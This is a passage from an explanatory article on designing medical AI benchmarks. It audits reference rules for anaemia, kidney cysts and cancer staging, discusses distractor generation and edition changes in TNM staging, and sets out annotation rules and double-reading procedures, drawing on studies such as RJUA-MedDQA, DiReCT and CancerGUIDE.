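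A context should also specify the patients it applies to. WHO uses lower thresholds in pregnancy and adjusts for smoking and altitude. For someone who lives at 2,000 to 2,499 metres, it subtracts 14 g/L from the measured value, so a woman who measures 125 g/L counts as having 111 g/L and is mildly anaemic. Shanghai is near sea level and hardly needs the altitude adjustment, but a hospital at high altitude would need it if it reused the entry.

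The entry can also contradict the answers to the benchmark's normal-or-abnormal questions, which rely on the range printed on the report. The hospital in *Investigation of the correlation between platelet antibodies and peripheral blood cytopenia* uses a normal haemoglobin range of 115–150 g/L for women. If a report printed that range, a woman with 117 g/L would have normal haemoglobin under one reference label and mild anaemia under another.

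The same study resolves the overlap with a note that each band excludes its upper limit. Its bands for men are 60–90 for moderate anaemia and 90–130 for mild, so a result of exactly 90 is mild.

An entry's title can also cause errors when it is narrower than the content. If the entry "Mild Anemia" covers moderate cases too, a urologist with a report showing 75 g/L might search for "moderate anaemia", find nothing and write a second entry, perhaps with different thresholds. A urologist who knows what the entry covers might attach it instead. If the program then uses the title as the answer, the reference label is wrong even though the urologist read the report correctly.

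### A worked audit: kidney cysts

The kidney cyst entry is harder to check because its rules depend on more than size. It recommends monitoring for cysts under 3.5 cm that don't affect kidney function, needle drainage for cysts of 4 to 8 cm, and surgery for cysts that are over 8 cm or press on the renal pelvis. If a cyst is suspected or confirmed to be cancerous, the entry recommends removing part of the kidney, or all of it if necessary.

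No rule covers a cyst from 3.5 cm up to 4 cm, unless it presses on the renal pelvis or looks cancerous. A painful 3 cm cyst has no rule either, because monitoring is only for cysts without symptoms. Some rules also overlap, so a 5 cm cyst that presses on the renal pelvis qualifies for both drainage and surgery.

One way to find all such cases is to list every combination of findings. There are four size bands (under 3.5 cm, 3.5 to just under 4, 4 to 8, and over 8). The cyst may or may not cause symptoms, press on the renal pelvis, or look cancerous. Leaving kidney function aside, that makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 kinds of patient. Reading the rules literally gives this result:

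| Rules that apply | Kinds of patient, as written | After putting the rules in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Exactly one | 13 | 29 |
| More than one | 16 | 0 |

The last column adds an instruction to check the rules in order, from suspected cancer to surgery, drainage and monitoring, and to stop at the first one that applies. Any urologist would put cancer first without being told, so the 16 overlaps are less alarming than they look, but an AI system that has to follow the passage may need the instruction. The three gaps are more serious because ordering the rules can't fill them. A urologist has to decide what to advise for a painful cyst under 3.5 cm, and for a cyst of 3.5 to 4 cm with or without symptoms.

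### Checks for every context

A program can run part of this audit. For rules that depend on a single number, it sorts the ranges from lowest to highest and compares the end of each range with the start of the next:

gap = start of next range − end of this range

A negative result means that the ranges overlap. If the result is zero, whether the ranges overlap depends on the wording. For example, "60 to 90" and "90 to 120" both include 90, while "under 90" and "90 or over" don't overlap. A positive result means that some values may have no rule. For cysts, the gap is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 cm. Radiologists commonly measure to the nearest millimetre, so five possible sizes, from 3.5 to 3.9 cm, fall into the gap. WHO's ranges of 110–119 and 120 or over also leave a gap, but no value falls into it if the laboratory reports whole numbers.

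A person has to compare each title with its text. One simple test is to show a second urologist only the title and ask which patients the entry covers. "Malignant Prostate Tumor (Low PSA)" would probably fail because its text describes both high and low PSA without defining either. The entry is also filed under Examination-Disease, although it describes how much tumour a patient with known cancer has.

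Duplicates are likely when several people add entries and search by title. The 178 contexts form 15,753 pairs, too many to read, but software can find the most similar entry for each context. That leaves at most 178 pairs for a specialist to review. When two entries give different thresholds for the same condition, the specialist has to choose one and recheck the reports tagged with the other.

Each context also needs a source and a date. The published examples have neither, so a reader can't tell whether a rule comes from the national guideline or from one urologist's habits. Both are legitimate, but a rule from experience should include the name of the doctor who wrote it so that others can question it. The date matters because guidelines change. WHO's new guideline, published in 2024, the same year as RJUA-MedDQA, changed the hemoglobin threshold for anemia in children aged 6 to 23 months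 to 105 g/L.

### Matching passages to finished answers

Lyu and colleagues used contexts differently in RJUA-QA, the earlier consultation dataset from the same two institutions. Experts extracted passages from guidelines, a language model matched the passages to questions, and people checked the matches. One question, about a 71-year-old man who gets up several times a night, already had a labelled diagnosis of an enlarged prostate, and the matched passage served as evidence for it.

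This makes the label less dependent on the context. If the model picks the wrong passage for the man with the enlarged prostate, the diagnosis is still right and only the evidence is wrong. In RJUA-MedDQA, a wrong tag produces a wrong label. But RJUA-QA's method does less to make specialists use the same rules, because it brings in the passage after the answer exists. Also, a person checking one plausible passage can confirm that it fits, but may not notice that a better one is missing.

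### A graph of diagnostic steps

*DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used a more structured design. It contains 511 hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, an American database of intensive care patients. Before labelling began, eight specialists turned diagnostic guidelines into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The graph has 25 parts, one for each disease category, such as asthma or stroke.

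The graph contains diagnoses and the findings that support them, called premises. Some links run from a premise to the diagnosis it supports, and others run from a diagnosis to a more specific one. In the heart failure graph, breathlessness or swollen ankles support "suspected heart failure". A raised level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, leads to "strongly suspected", and an abnormal heart ultrasound leads to "heart failure". The last step divides patients into three groups by ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left side of the heart pumps out with each beat.

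There are 101 diagnoses, including 65 final diagnoses at the end of a path. Nine physicians labelled the notes, starting from the discharge diagnosis in the record and tracing the path that leads to it. For each premise on the path, they marked the matching text in the note and explained why it supports the diagnosis. They marked an average of 8.5 findings per note, and three senior experts checked the work.

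A graph shows each step, so a reviewer can see exactly where a physician's reasoning departs from the guideline, but its rules can still contain mistakes. The graph released with *MIMIC-IV-Ext-DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and Qian, 2025) defines three heart failure groups by ejection fractions of "<40%", "41~49%" and ">50%". A patient at exactly 40% or 50% belongs to none of them. Doctors often round ejection fractions to the nearest 5%, which makes this gap worse than it seems.

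The physicians also altered 73 of the notes (14%), adding a finding that the graph required but the record lacked. For example, if a patient had a discharge diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia but no sputum result, they would write that the culture had grown bacteria. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the notes less faithful to the originals. It also removes the realistic difficulty of working from an incomplete record. GPT-4 Turbo, using the full graph, found the recorded diagnosis in 26% of these notes before the additions and 59% afterwards. In 13 of the original notes it stopped before reaching a final diagnosis, which was arguably the right response to missing evidence.

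Wang and colleagues say that the graph makes the labels more consistent, but they do not report agreement between annotators. The closest figures they give are for the scoring rather than the labels, and compare automatic grading with the judgement of three physicians on 100 notes. Agreement was 0.89 to 0.90 on whether two findings matched and 0.84 to 0.88 on whether two explanations did. All four averages lie outside the confidence intervals printed beside them, so the figures contain an error. Agreement between annotators on the final answer would have meant little anyway, because they knew the discharge diagnosis.

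### Turning titles into wrong answers

RJUA-MedDQA's contexts also supply the distractors, the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. A language model called BERT converts each title into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then compares two titles, with embeddings u and v, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. For each question where the urologist inferred the answer, the program offers the title of the correct context and, as wrong options, the three titles most similar to it. It spreads the correct answers evenly over the four positions, so a system gains nothing by always choosing the first.

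Distractors with titles similar to the answer make harder questions than random ones. If the answer is "Mild Anemia", "Renal Cysts Treatment" is easy to rule out. But the most similar title may also be correct. If the database had another entry called "Low haemoglobin", it would be an obvious choice of distractor for "Mild Anemia", and a system that picked it would be marked wrong for a correct answer. The method is therefore most likely to fail where the database contains duplicates.

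A report with two diagnoses creates a similar problem. If a patient has both an enlarged prostate and prostatitis, the title for one could appear as a wrong answer to a question about the other. The program can avoid this by excluding every title that the urologists attached to the report, but Jin and colleagues don't mention such a step. Excluding those titles still wouldn't catch a suspected diagnosis, because the urologists didn't tag suspected diagnoses.

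If 10% of questions have a second correct option, a system that knows all the answers and picks at random between the two correct options will score 95% on average. A specialist could find most of these questions by reading the four options beside the report, without knowing which one the program had marked correct.

Choosing distractors by similar wording can also make them too easy. There are only four Disease-Status contexts, so a question about status needs all of them to fill its four options. If the program used titles of other types instead, a system could rule some out without reading the report, such as a treatment offered as the answer to a question about stage.

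### How much the contexts help

Jin and colleagues ran four systems on the clinical questions with and without the contexts. These are the systems' accuracies on the multiple-choice questions. The results date from 2024, and current models would probably score higher.

| System (2024) | Laboratory, without | Laboratory, with | Other reports, without | Other reports, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
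| Qwen-VL-Plus, from the image | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V, from the image | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, from ESRA text | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, from ESRA text | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The contexts removed about half of GPT-4's errors on laboratory reports and a tenth of its errors on other reports, probably because the laboratory contexts are simpler. Those that link a result to a disease average 63 characters and often require only comparing a number with a threshold. Treatment contexts average 311 characters and, like the one on kidney cysts, can have several branches. The smaller gain may also be partly due to chance. If the 1,228 questions are split evenly between the two kinds of report, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points.

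Qwen-VL-Plus gained almost nothing. Its scores are close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, and a threshold helps little when the model can't find the number in the image. The short-answer results are less informative, and at least one is misprinted. Qwen's score on scan and pathology reports falls from 0.06 to 0.01, but the table lists the change as +0.02.

Some of GPT-4's gain on laboratory reports may come from the context supplying the benchmark's conventions, rather than medical knowledge the model lacked. For a haemoglobin of 95 g/L, a system that follows WHO's classification will answer "moderate anaemia" and lose the point, but given the context, it can answer "mild". Newer models have more medical knowledge, but they still can't predict which convention a benchmark uses, so contexts may still help them with such questions.

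DiReCT provides clearer evidence of this effect. Wang and colleagues asked four models for the final diagnosis with four levels of help: none, a list of the 65 possible diagnoses, the diagnostic steps from the graph, and those steps with their premises.

| Model (2024) | No help | List of diagnoses | Steps | Steps and premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
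| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 7% to 64% when given the list, which contains no medical rules. Without the list, the wording of its diagnosis often didn't match the label. The premises, which contain the thresholds and symptoms, didn't improve its accuracy. The weaker models benefited from the steps, but the prompts also differed, and Wang and colleagues warn that the comparison with the first two columns isn't fair.

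The premises improved GPT-4 Turbo's explanations. Among the findings that both the model and the physicians identified, the share with a matching reason and diagnosis rose from 48% with the steps alone to 65% with the premises. But the physicians had written their explanations by following the same graph, so the premises gave the model part of the reference answers.

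## Rules for labelling diagnosis, stage and treatment advice

Two urologists can read the same scan report, agree that it probably shows prostate cancer, and still record different labels because only one of them counts probable diagnoses. Annotators therefore need a labelling manual as well as shared contexts. The manual should contain written rules for turning what they read into an answer, with separate rules for diagnosis, stage and advice.

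### Diagnosis

Jin and colleagues accepted both diagnoses stated in the report and those the urologists inferred from the findings. Copying a stated diagnosis is safer, provided the annotator takes it from the report's conclusion and not from the provisional "clinical diagnosis". If the conclusion doesn't fit the findings, as when an ultrasound report describes a 2 cm kidney stone but concludes "no abnormality", the annotator should send the report to the adjudicator instead of choosing between them. Marking each diagnosis as stated or inferred also lets developers score reading and medical reasoning separately.

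RJUA-MedDQA allows several diagnoses or none. Asking only for the main diagnosis would make scoring easier, but choosing it is often arbitrary. If a scan shows an enlarged prostate and bladder stones, the main diagnosis depends on why the patient came. Annotators can still disagree when several diagnoses are allowed, because an enlarged prostate can cause bladder stones and some urologists would list only the cause. A workable rule is to list every condition that needs its own treatment or follow-up, under the most specific name that the report supports.

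The hardest choice is how to handle suspected diagnoses. Radiologists write "suspicious for", "cannot exclude" and "consider", but they don't all mean the same probability by these phrases. Jin and colleagues left out all suspicious findings, which makes the labels clearer because annotators needn't guess how sure the radiologist was.

Agreement on diagnoses can be poor. In *Extraction of clinical data on major pulmonary diseases from unstructured radiologic reports*, lung specialists labelled diseases from written reports at several hospitals. Their agreement, measured by a multi-reader form of kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 for chest X-ray reports and from 0.56 to 0.87 for CT reports. For CT, it was generally lower for active tuberculosis than for other diseases. Hedged wording in the reports may be part of the reason, since doctors usually need a laboratory test to confirm active tuberculosis,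 but the study didn't examine this.

Leaving out suspected diagnoses also makes the benchmark less realistic, because much of a urologist's work starts with a suspicion. Under RJUA-MedDQA's rule, a prostate scan that is "highly suspicious for cancer" gets no cancer label, just like a normal scan. An AI system that reports the suspicion gives the more useful answer but may lose a point for it. The rule also fits badly with the advice labels, because urologists order a biopsy when they suspect cancer but have not confirmed it. The benchmark's own entry on kidney cysts recommends surgery when cancer is "suspected or confirmed".

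Recording the degree of certainty separately would keep this information. The manual could say:

> List every diagnosis that the report's conclusion states or that a context supports. Mark each as stated or inferred, and as confirmed, suspected or ruled out. If the report supports none, leave the list empty.

Developers could then base the main score on confirmed diagnoses and report the suspected ones separately. Annotators would still disagree about borderline wording, so the manual should list common phrases and the category for each.

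### Stage: copying or deriving

A stage copied from the record reflects the treating doctor's knowledge, but also their mistakes and level of detail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ClinBench* includes 774 lung cancer cases with stages taken from an American collection of tumour records. Among the sample cases on its website, four patients have the same tumour category (T2a) and no cancer in the lymph nodes (N0). Three are labelled "Stage IB" and the fourth "Stage I". Both labels are correct, since IB is part of stage I, but the benchmark accepts only answers that match the label exactly. A system that gives the more precise "Stage IB" for the fourth patient could be marked wrong.

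Deriving the stage from its components avoids this, but only works if the report gives the components. Another patient in the sample is labelled "Stage IA" with a node category of NX, which means nobody assessed the lymph nodes. Cancer in those nodes would mean a higher stage. The treating doctor may have seen clear nodes on a scan, but someone reading only the pathology report couldn't know that.

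### A worked example: staging myeloma

The International Staging System (ISS) for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, is simple enough to work through completely. Researchers developed it from the data of 10,750 patients in 17 countries, according to *The past, present, and future of myeloma staging and risk prognostication*. It uses the blood levels of two proteins, beta-2 microglobulin and albumin:

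- Stage I: beta-2 microglobulin below 3.5 mg/L and albumin at least 3.5 g/dL
- Stage III: beta-2 microglobulin 5.5 mg/L or above
- Stage II: everything else

"Everything else" shouldn't include patients just because a result is missing. If beta-2 microglobulin is 3.2 and there is no albumin result, the patient could be in stage I or II, depending on the albumin, but a carelessly written program would rule out stages I and III and assign stage II. It is better to check which stages are possible across all values of the missing result. If there is only one, the annotator can record it. Otherwise the annotator should abstain.

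| Beta-2 microglobulin (mg/L) | Albumin (g/dL) | Possible stages | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 | 3.8 | I | I |
| 3.2 | 3.1 | II | II |
| 3.2 | Missing | I or II | Abstain |
| 4.5 | Missing | II | II |
| 6.0 | Missing | III | III |
| Missing | 3.1 | II or III | Abstain |
| Missing | 3.8 | I, II or III | Abstain |

The same test works for other staging systems. In lung cancer, distant metastases mean stage IV whatever the size of the tumour, so a missing T category doesn't affect the stage for those patients.

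The manual should print the staging rule in full, because published versions differ. *Novel agents in the treatment of multiple myeloma* gives the version above. In *Epidemiology, Staging, and Management of Multiple Myeloma*, stage III requires a level "greater than" 5.5, so a patient at exactly 5.5 would be in stage II. *Comparison of [68Ga]-FAPI PET/CT and [18F]-FDG PET/CT in Multiple Myeloma* used beta-2 microglobulin alone. A patient with levels of 3.2 and 3.1, as in the second row of the table, would then be in stage I instead of II. Annotators who looked up the rule themselves could follow any of the three versions.

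Units can also cause errors. Many laboratories report albumin in grams per litre, so a result of 31 means 3.1 g/dL, which is low. An annotator who compared 31 with the threshold of 3.5 g/dL would think the result was far above it.

The question must also give a date. Researchers designed the ISS for newly diagnosed patients, and treatment changes the blood results used to calculate it. The stage calculated from last week's blood test may therefore differ from the stage at diagnosis. Moll and colleagues asked for the stage on a given date and accepted only results from the 90 days before it.

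### Which edition of the staging system?

Experts revise staging systems as they learn more about survival, so the same disease can have a different stage under a new edition. The ninth edition of the TNM system for lung cancer came into use in January 2025, according to *From TNM 8 to TNM 9*. Its main change concerns N2, the category for cancer that has spread to lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumour or just below the point where the windpipe divides. The new edition splits N2 by whether the cancer affects one group of these nodes, called a station (N2a), or several (N2b). Patients with N2b generally do worse.

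*Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* lists the effects on stage. All the patients in this table have no distant metastases.

| Tumour and nodes | Eighth edition | Ninth edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 N1 | IIB | IIA |
| T1 N2a | IIIA | IIB |
| T1 N2b | IIIA | IIIA |
| T2 N2a | IIIA | IIIA |
| T2 N2b | IIIA | IIIB |
| T3 N2a | IIIB | IIIA |
| T3 N2b | IIIB | IIIB |
| T4 N2a or N2b | IIIB | IIIB |

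One of its examples is a 65-year-old man with a 3 cm tumour and cancer in a single N2 station. He has stage IIB disease under the ninth edition and stage IIIA under the eighth. If his reference label came from the eighth edition, a system that correctly applied the ninth would be marked wrong.

*Validation of IASLC 9th edition TNM classification for lung cancer* restaged 4,029 patients who had undergone surgery. The published changes add up to 316 patients (7.8%) with a new stage, 260 lower and 56 higher. Among the 352 patients with N2 disease, 165 (47%) changed stage, so a benchmark with many N2 patients could have a large share of outdated labels.

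Recalculating the labels isn't always possible. If an old report gives only "T1 N2", the ninth-edition stage could be IIB or IIIA, so the annotator has to abstain. "T4 N2" is stage IIIB either way. *Imaging patterns and recommendations for diagnosis, staging, and management of lung cancer* advises radiologists to name every affected station. Annotators should record the stations too, so that the team can recalculate the stage later without rereading the reports.

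The date of a report doesn't reliably show which staging edition it uses. *Prognostic impact of stage reclassification and N2 subclassification* gives the official start of the ninth edition as 2024, not 2025, and hospitals don't all switch on the same day. Older data can be even more confusing. One patient in the sample from Stanford AIMS Lab has T3 N2 disease and the label "Stage IIIA". The eighth edition would give IIIB, and the ninth would give IIIA only if a single lymph node station was affected. The label probably follows an earlier edition, but the published item doesn't specify one.

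A change of edition can also affect treatment labels. If a context recommends a treatment for "stage IIIA", some patients will enter or leave that group even though their cancer hasn't changed. *Contemporary Lung Cancer Nodal Staging and Therapeutic Decision-Making* recommends using the distinction between N2a and N2b to help judge whether surgery is feasible, but not as the only basis for deciding who should have drug treatment around the operation. Any context that refers to a stage should therefore name the edition it uses.

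### How well do readers agree on stage?

Few studies directly test how well specialists agree when they stage patients from written reports. In *Comparative accuracy of spectral computed tomography and conventional computed tomography*, two readers staged colorectal cancer from scans. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 for overall stage but only 0.53 to 0.60 for lymph nodes, partly because the kappa for overall stage gives partial credit for near misses and the kappa for nodes doesn't. Specialists reading a written report don't have to judge the scan, so they would probably agree more often than these readers if the report names the node category, but perhaps not if it only mentions "borderline nodes".

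Doctors also sometimes write two categories, such as "T3/4", when they are unsure. *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, a Dutch study of specialist teams, counted the higher one, on the grounds that doctors plan for the worse possibility. Under the TNM system's general rules, however, doctors should choose the lower category when in doubt. The TNM rule seems better for a benchmark because AI systems are more likely to have learned it.

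These points can go into a single rule:

The annotator should copy the stage as written, with its date and edition. Separately, the annotator should record the stage's components and use them to derive the stage under the edition named in the question. If the two stages differ, the annotator should tell the adjudicator. If a missing component could change the derived stage, the annotator should abstain and name that component.

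### Three meanings of "treatment"

"What is the treatment?" can mean what the patient received, what a guideline recommends or what this specialist would advise. For the man with the 5.2 cm kidney cyst, the correct answers to these three questions could be surgery at another hospital, needle drainage and monitoring, respectively.

The treatment a patient received is the easiest to verify, but a report often doesn't explain why the patient received it. *CancerGUIDE* lists patients' preferences, the availability of drugs, hospital policies and doctors' experience among the reasons care departs from guidelines. An AI system that sees only the report can't be expected to guess these reasons.

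Other specialists can look up a guideline's recommendation, but it needs a version number, and many patients don't fit neatly into the guideline's categories. A specialist's own advice can take the whole patient into account, but specialists often disagree about treatment, so one person's opinion makes a weak reference label.

The manual should have annotators record the three answers separately:

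Annotators should record the treatment given, with its dates, and the guideline's recommendation, with the version and the step that supports it. They should record their own advice only if the question asks for it, and give a reason if it differs from the guideline.

### Tracing patients through a guideline

*CancerGUIDE*, a project by researchers at Microsoft and Stanford, bases its labels on the lung cancer guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. The guideline is a series of decision pages. At each step, the doctor checks a fact about the patient, such as the cancer's stage or a genetic test result, and follows the matching branch, until a branch ends in a treatment.

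The team turned these pages into a tree of 3,302 numbered nodes. They structured some pages by hand, and a language model structured the rest, using those pages as examples. Software checked the format, but no clinician checked the content of the finished tree. If the model misread a branch, the physicians may have followed the error.

Twelve of the 13 physicians were board-certified oncologists and the other was still in specialist training. They had an average of 13 years' experience. The patients had non-small cell lung cancer, the commonest type, and their notes averaged about 55,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 words. For each patient, the physician did the following:

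1. They read the note and found the patient's starting point in the guideline.
2. They recorded the number of every node on the patient's path, such as "NSCL-1-1", without skipping any.
3. If the patient's treatment had not yet reached an end point, they continued along the recommended path as far as the note allowed.
4. They ticked a box if the care followed the guideline. If it didn't, they left the box empty and explained why.

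The team instructed annotators not to speculate beyond the note. It also banned them from using AI and enforced the ban with time-tracking software and occasional screenshots.

The resulting labels are detailed enough for a reviewer to find the step at which two physicians disagreed. But they combine two of the three meanings of treatment. The first part of a path describes the care the patient received, while any continuation describes what the guideline recommends next. When care departed from the guideline, the instructions were to record the path the patient actually followed, so the label doesn't show what the guideline would have recommended.

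### Path overlap and treatment match

*CancerGUIDE* scores an answer in two ways. Path overlap compares the nodes in the system's path, P, with those in the physician's path, R:

path overlap = number of nodes in both P and R / number of different nodes in P or R

Treatment match is 1 if the two paths end at the same treatment and 0 if they don't. For example, if the physician's path is A → B → C → D, where D is the treatment, treatment match is 1 only if the other path also ends at D.

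| System's path | Nodes in both | Different nodes in total | Path overlap | Treatment match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A → B → C → D | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A → C → D | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A → B → C → E | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A → F → G → H | 1 | 7 | 0.14 | 0 |

Path overlap gives credit for following most of the guideline correctly, but it doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. In the third row, the score would be 0.60 whether E was a reasonable alternative or a dangerous drug. The order of the nodes doesn't affect the score either.

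The best systems in 2025, o3 and a version of GPT-5, matched the physician's treatment in 36% of cases. GPT-5's path overlap was 0.48. The models had particular trouble staging tumours and recognising care that departed from the guideline.

Two physicians labelled each of 11 cases and chose the same treatment in seven (64%), with an average path overlap of 0.69. With only 11 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 35% to 85%. Two of the four disagreements were about whether the care had followed the guideline, and the team removed those cases from the benchmark. In the third, one physician had made assumptions about the patient's history that weren't in the note. The fourth was a simple staging error. Clearer rules or a check of the stage could have prevented at least two of the four disagreements.

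The team also tried replacing the physicians' labels with a model's answers. The model answered each case ten times, and if its answers were consistent enough, the most common one became the label. These labels ranked the models in nearly the same order as the physicians' labels did, with a correlation of 0.88. They are useful for a rough comparison, but a model that repeats the same mistake ten times will produce a wrong label. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, consistency was almost unrelated to choosing the right treatment.

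### Guideline answers and treatments actually given

A much larger benchmark separates guideline recommendations from treatments given. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,586 questions from NCCN guidelines for 69 types of cancer and 419 from published case reports on colorectal cancer. The answer to a guideline question is the recommended next step, while the answer to a case question is the treatment that the patient's doctors chose.

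A language model interpreted the guideline pages, and ordinary software assembled the results into questions and answers, so no specialist wrote the questions. When the NCCN publishes a new edition, the team can update the labels by running the process again, which costs much less than asking oncologists to start over. The risk is that the model repeats a misreading across many questions.

Two oncologists therefore checked 80 reference answers, all from questions that none of the nine tested models had answered correctly. Only two answers (2.5%) were judged wrong by both oncologists, and both could find 76 (95%) in the guideline. This is reassuring for the guideline questions, but the sample included only three case questions. The oncologists could also call an answer "arguable", and the 2.5% excludes those answers.

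Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the treatment in a case question is often not the one a guideline would recommend. For 66% of the case questions, none of the nine models found the reference answer, compared with 36% of the guideline questions. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been good advice. The models dated from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but more medical knowledge won't help a model predict an unusual choice that the report doesn't explain.

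The benchmark also includes 348 questions for which the right response is to ask for missing information. For example, some drugs for advanced colorectal cancer work only if the tumour lacks certain mutations, so a system should ask for the genetic test before recommending them. A response counted as correct only if it declined to answer and named the missing information. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 24% of these questions right.

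The paper is less clear about how often a system should request more information or evidence before answering. It describes 920 other questions as choices between permitted treatments, but elsewhere counts them among those that require more information first. The share of guideline questions that call for such a request is 84% with these 920 and 26% without them. A manual has to specify whether these questions call for a choice or a request, because annotators can't sensibly label them otherwise.

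### Rules common to all three labels

The labels for diagnosis, stage and treatment depend on which documents the annotator may use. Several of the rules below come from the myeloma benchmark by Moll and colleagues.

Each question has a cut-off date, and annotators ignore every document written after it. Otherwise a later biopsy could reveal the answer to a question about an earlier scan. Some information also becomes too old to use. The myeloma questions accept a general fitness score only from the previous 180 days and a score for other illnesses only from the previous 365 days.

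When documents conflict, annotators use the most recent one before the cut-off. This usually works because doctors correct and update earlier findings, but hospital letters also repeat old text, so a pathology report should outrank a later letter that merely summarises it.

"No" means that a document rules something out, while "not documented" means that the record doesn't mention it. The difference matters less when the record would almost certainly mention the event. For treatment questions, Moll and colleagues accepted "never given" and "not documented" as the same answer if the record contained no sign of the treatment. That is reasonable for a stem cell transplant, but less so for a short course of antibiotics from a family doctor.

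**Planned and given treatment.** A plan is not evidence that the patient received the treatment, and a record of what staff gave overrides an earlier plan. Moll and colleagues included this rule in the instructions for their AI system, but it doesn't appear in their published protocol for annotators. The system and the annotators should follow the same rule, or the system can lose points for applying a stricter rule than the annotators did.

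Annotators abstain when the documents don't clearly support an answer, and they name what is missing. These questions should stay in the benchmark because it needs some unanswerable questions.

### Applying the rules to a record

The following record is invented. The patient is a 67-year-old woman, and the cut-off date is 30 June 2026.

| Date | Document | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 March | Discharge letter | New diagnosis of multiple myeloma, confirmed by biopsy. Beta-2 microglobulin 3.4 mg/L, albumin 31 g/L |
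| 12 May | Clinic letter | Plan: start bortezomib and lenalidomide on 18 May |
| 20 May | Treatment record | Bortezomib given on 18 May. Lenalidomide postponed |
| 10 June | Laboratory report | Beta-2 microglobulin 3.2 mg/L. No albumin result |
| 15 June | CT report | Lung nodule, suspicious for cancer. Current medicines: bortezomib, lenalidomide |
| 8 July | Biopsy report | Lung nodule is benign |

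An annotator who follows the rules would record these labels:

| Question | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What are the diagnoses? | Multiple myeloma (confirmed), lung cancer (suspected) | The July biopsy is after the cut-off |
| What was the ISS stage at diagnosis? | II | Albumin was 3.1 g/dL, too low for stage I |
| What is the ISS stage on 30 June? | Abstain: no recent albumin | The March result is 102 days old, and 3.2 could mean stage I or II |
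| Has she received bortezomib? | Yes | The treatment record shows a dose |
| Has she had a PET/CT scan? | Not documented | No document mentions one |
| What does the guideline recommend for the nodule? | Abstain: no size given | The recommendation depends on the size |
| Is she taking lenalidomide? | Abstain: documents conflict | See below |

The label "lung cancer (suspected)" is correct even though the patient turned out not to have lung cancer, because it records what a careful reader could conclude on 30 June.

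Lenalidomide is the difficult case because two of the rules conflict. The CT report is the most recent document and lists the drug, which suggests "yes". The treatment record is the better source for what she received, and it suggests "no". She may have started the drug in June, or the radiologist may have copied the list from the May plan. The documents don't show which happened, so the annotator should abstain and explain the conflict to the adjudicator. If the manual always gave priority to the most recent document, the label would be "yes", and a system that identified the conflict would be marked wrong.

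## Reading each report twice and settling disagreements

The lenalidomide question goes to an adjudicator because the documents conflict. Often the documents are clear and two specialists still record different answers, because one overlooked a letter or understood the question differently. These disagreements show up only if two people read the same report without consulting each other. Clinical researchers use a similar safeguard, called double data entry, when they copy forms into a study database. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* defines it as two people entering each form independently and a third resolving the discrepancies. Annotators of medical reports also have to interpret what they read, so they disagree more.

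### The steps and their cost

The table gives the cost of each step for a hypothetical project in which four specialists label 100 patient files and a fifth settles their disagreements. Each reading takes 46.5 minutes, the average in *CancerGUIDE*. The other figures are rough guesses.

| Step | What it guards against | Specialist hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-hour training session for all five | Different interpretations of the manual | 10 |
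| Pilot: all four label the same five files, then all five discuss them for two hours | Unclear or missing rules | 25.5 |
| Form with restricted answers | Typing errors and differences in wording | Almost none |
| First reading | | 77.5 |
| Second reading, blind to the first | Oversights and personal habits | 77.5 |
| Adjudication of 40 files | Unresolved disagreements | 31 |
| Keeping the original labels | Agreement that nobody can check | None |

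The total is 221.5 hours, nearly three times as long as a single reading. A project can save money by using specialists only for questions that require them, as RJUA-MedDQA did.

Pilot rounds can be much larger than the one in the table. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on simulated consultations with chronically ill patients. Thirteen physicians each labelled 50 questions, producing 650 pilot labels for a benchmark of 1,939 questions, and then discussed the results as a group. The effort can be worthwhile. In the IBM project, the medical students' agreement rose with every pilot round.

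A restricted form prevents only some mistakes. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, double entry of lung-function results still left six errors in 1,100 values. Five were typing errors, including two wrong test dates. A form that rejects impossible values might have caught some of these. The sixth was a man recorded as a woman, which a drop-down list would have allowed.

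Breast screening provides large-scale evidence on blinding because two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data from 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. When the first reader recalled a woman for further tests, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. With blinding, the odds of recall were about 8% lower, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. A second reader who follows the first is particularly harmful in a benchmark, because their agreement looks like confirmation and the label never reaches the adjudicator.

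Screening also shows why someone has to settle disagreements between two readers. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. The second readers, who were blind to the first decision, recalled another 612 women. Of these, 82 had cancers the first readers had missed, and 530 didn't have cancer.

### The Munich myeloma study

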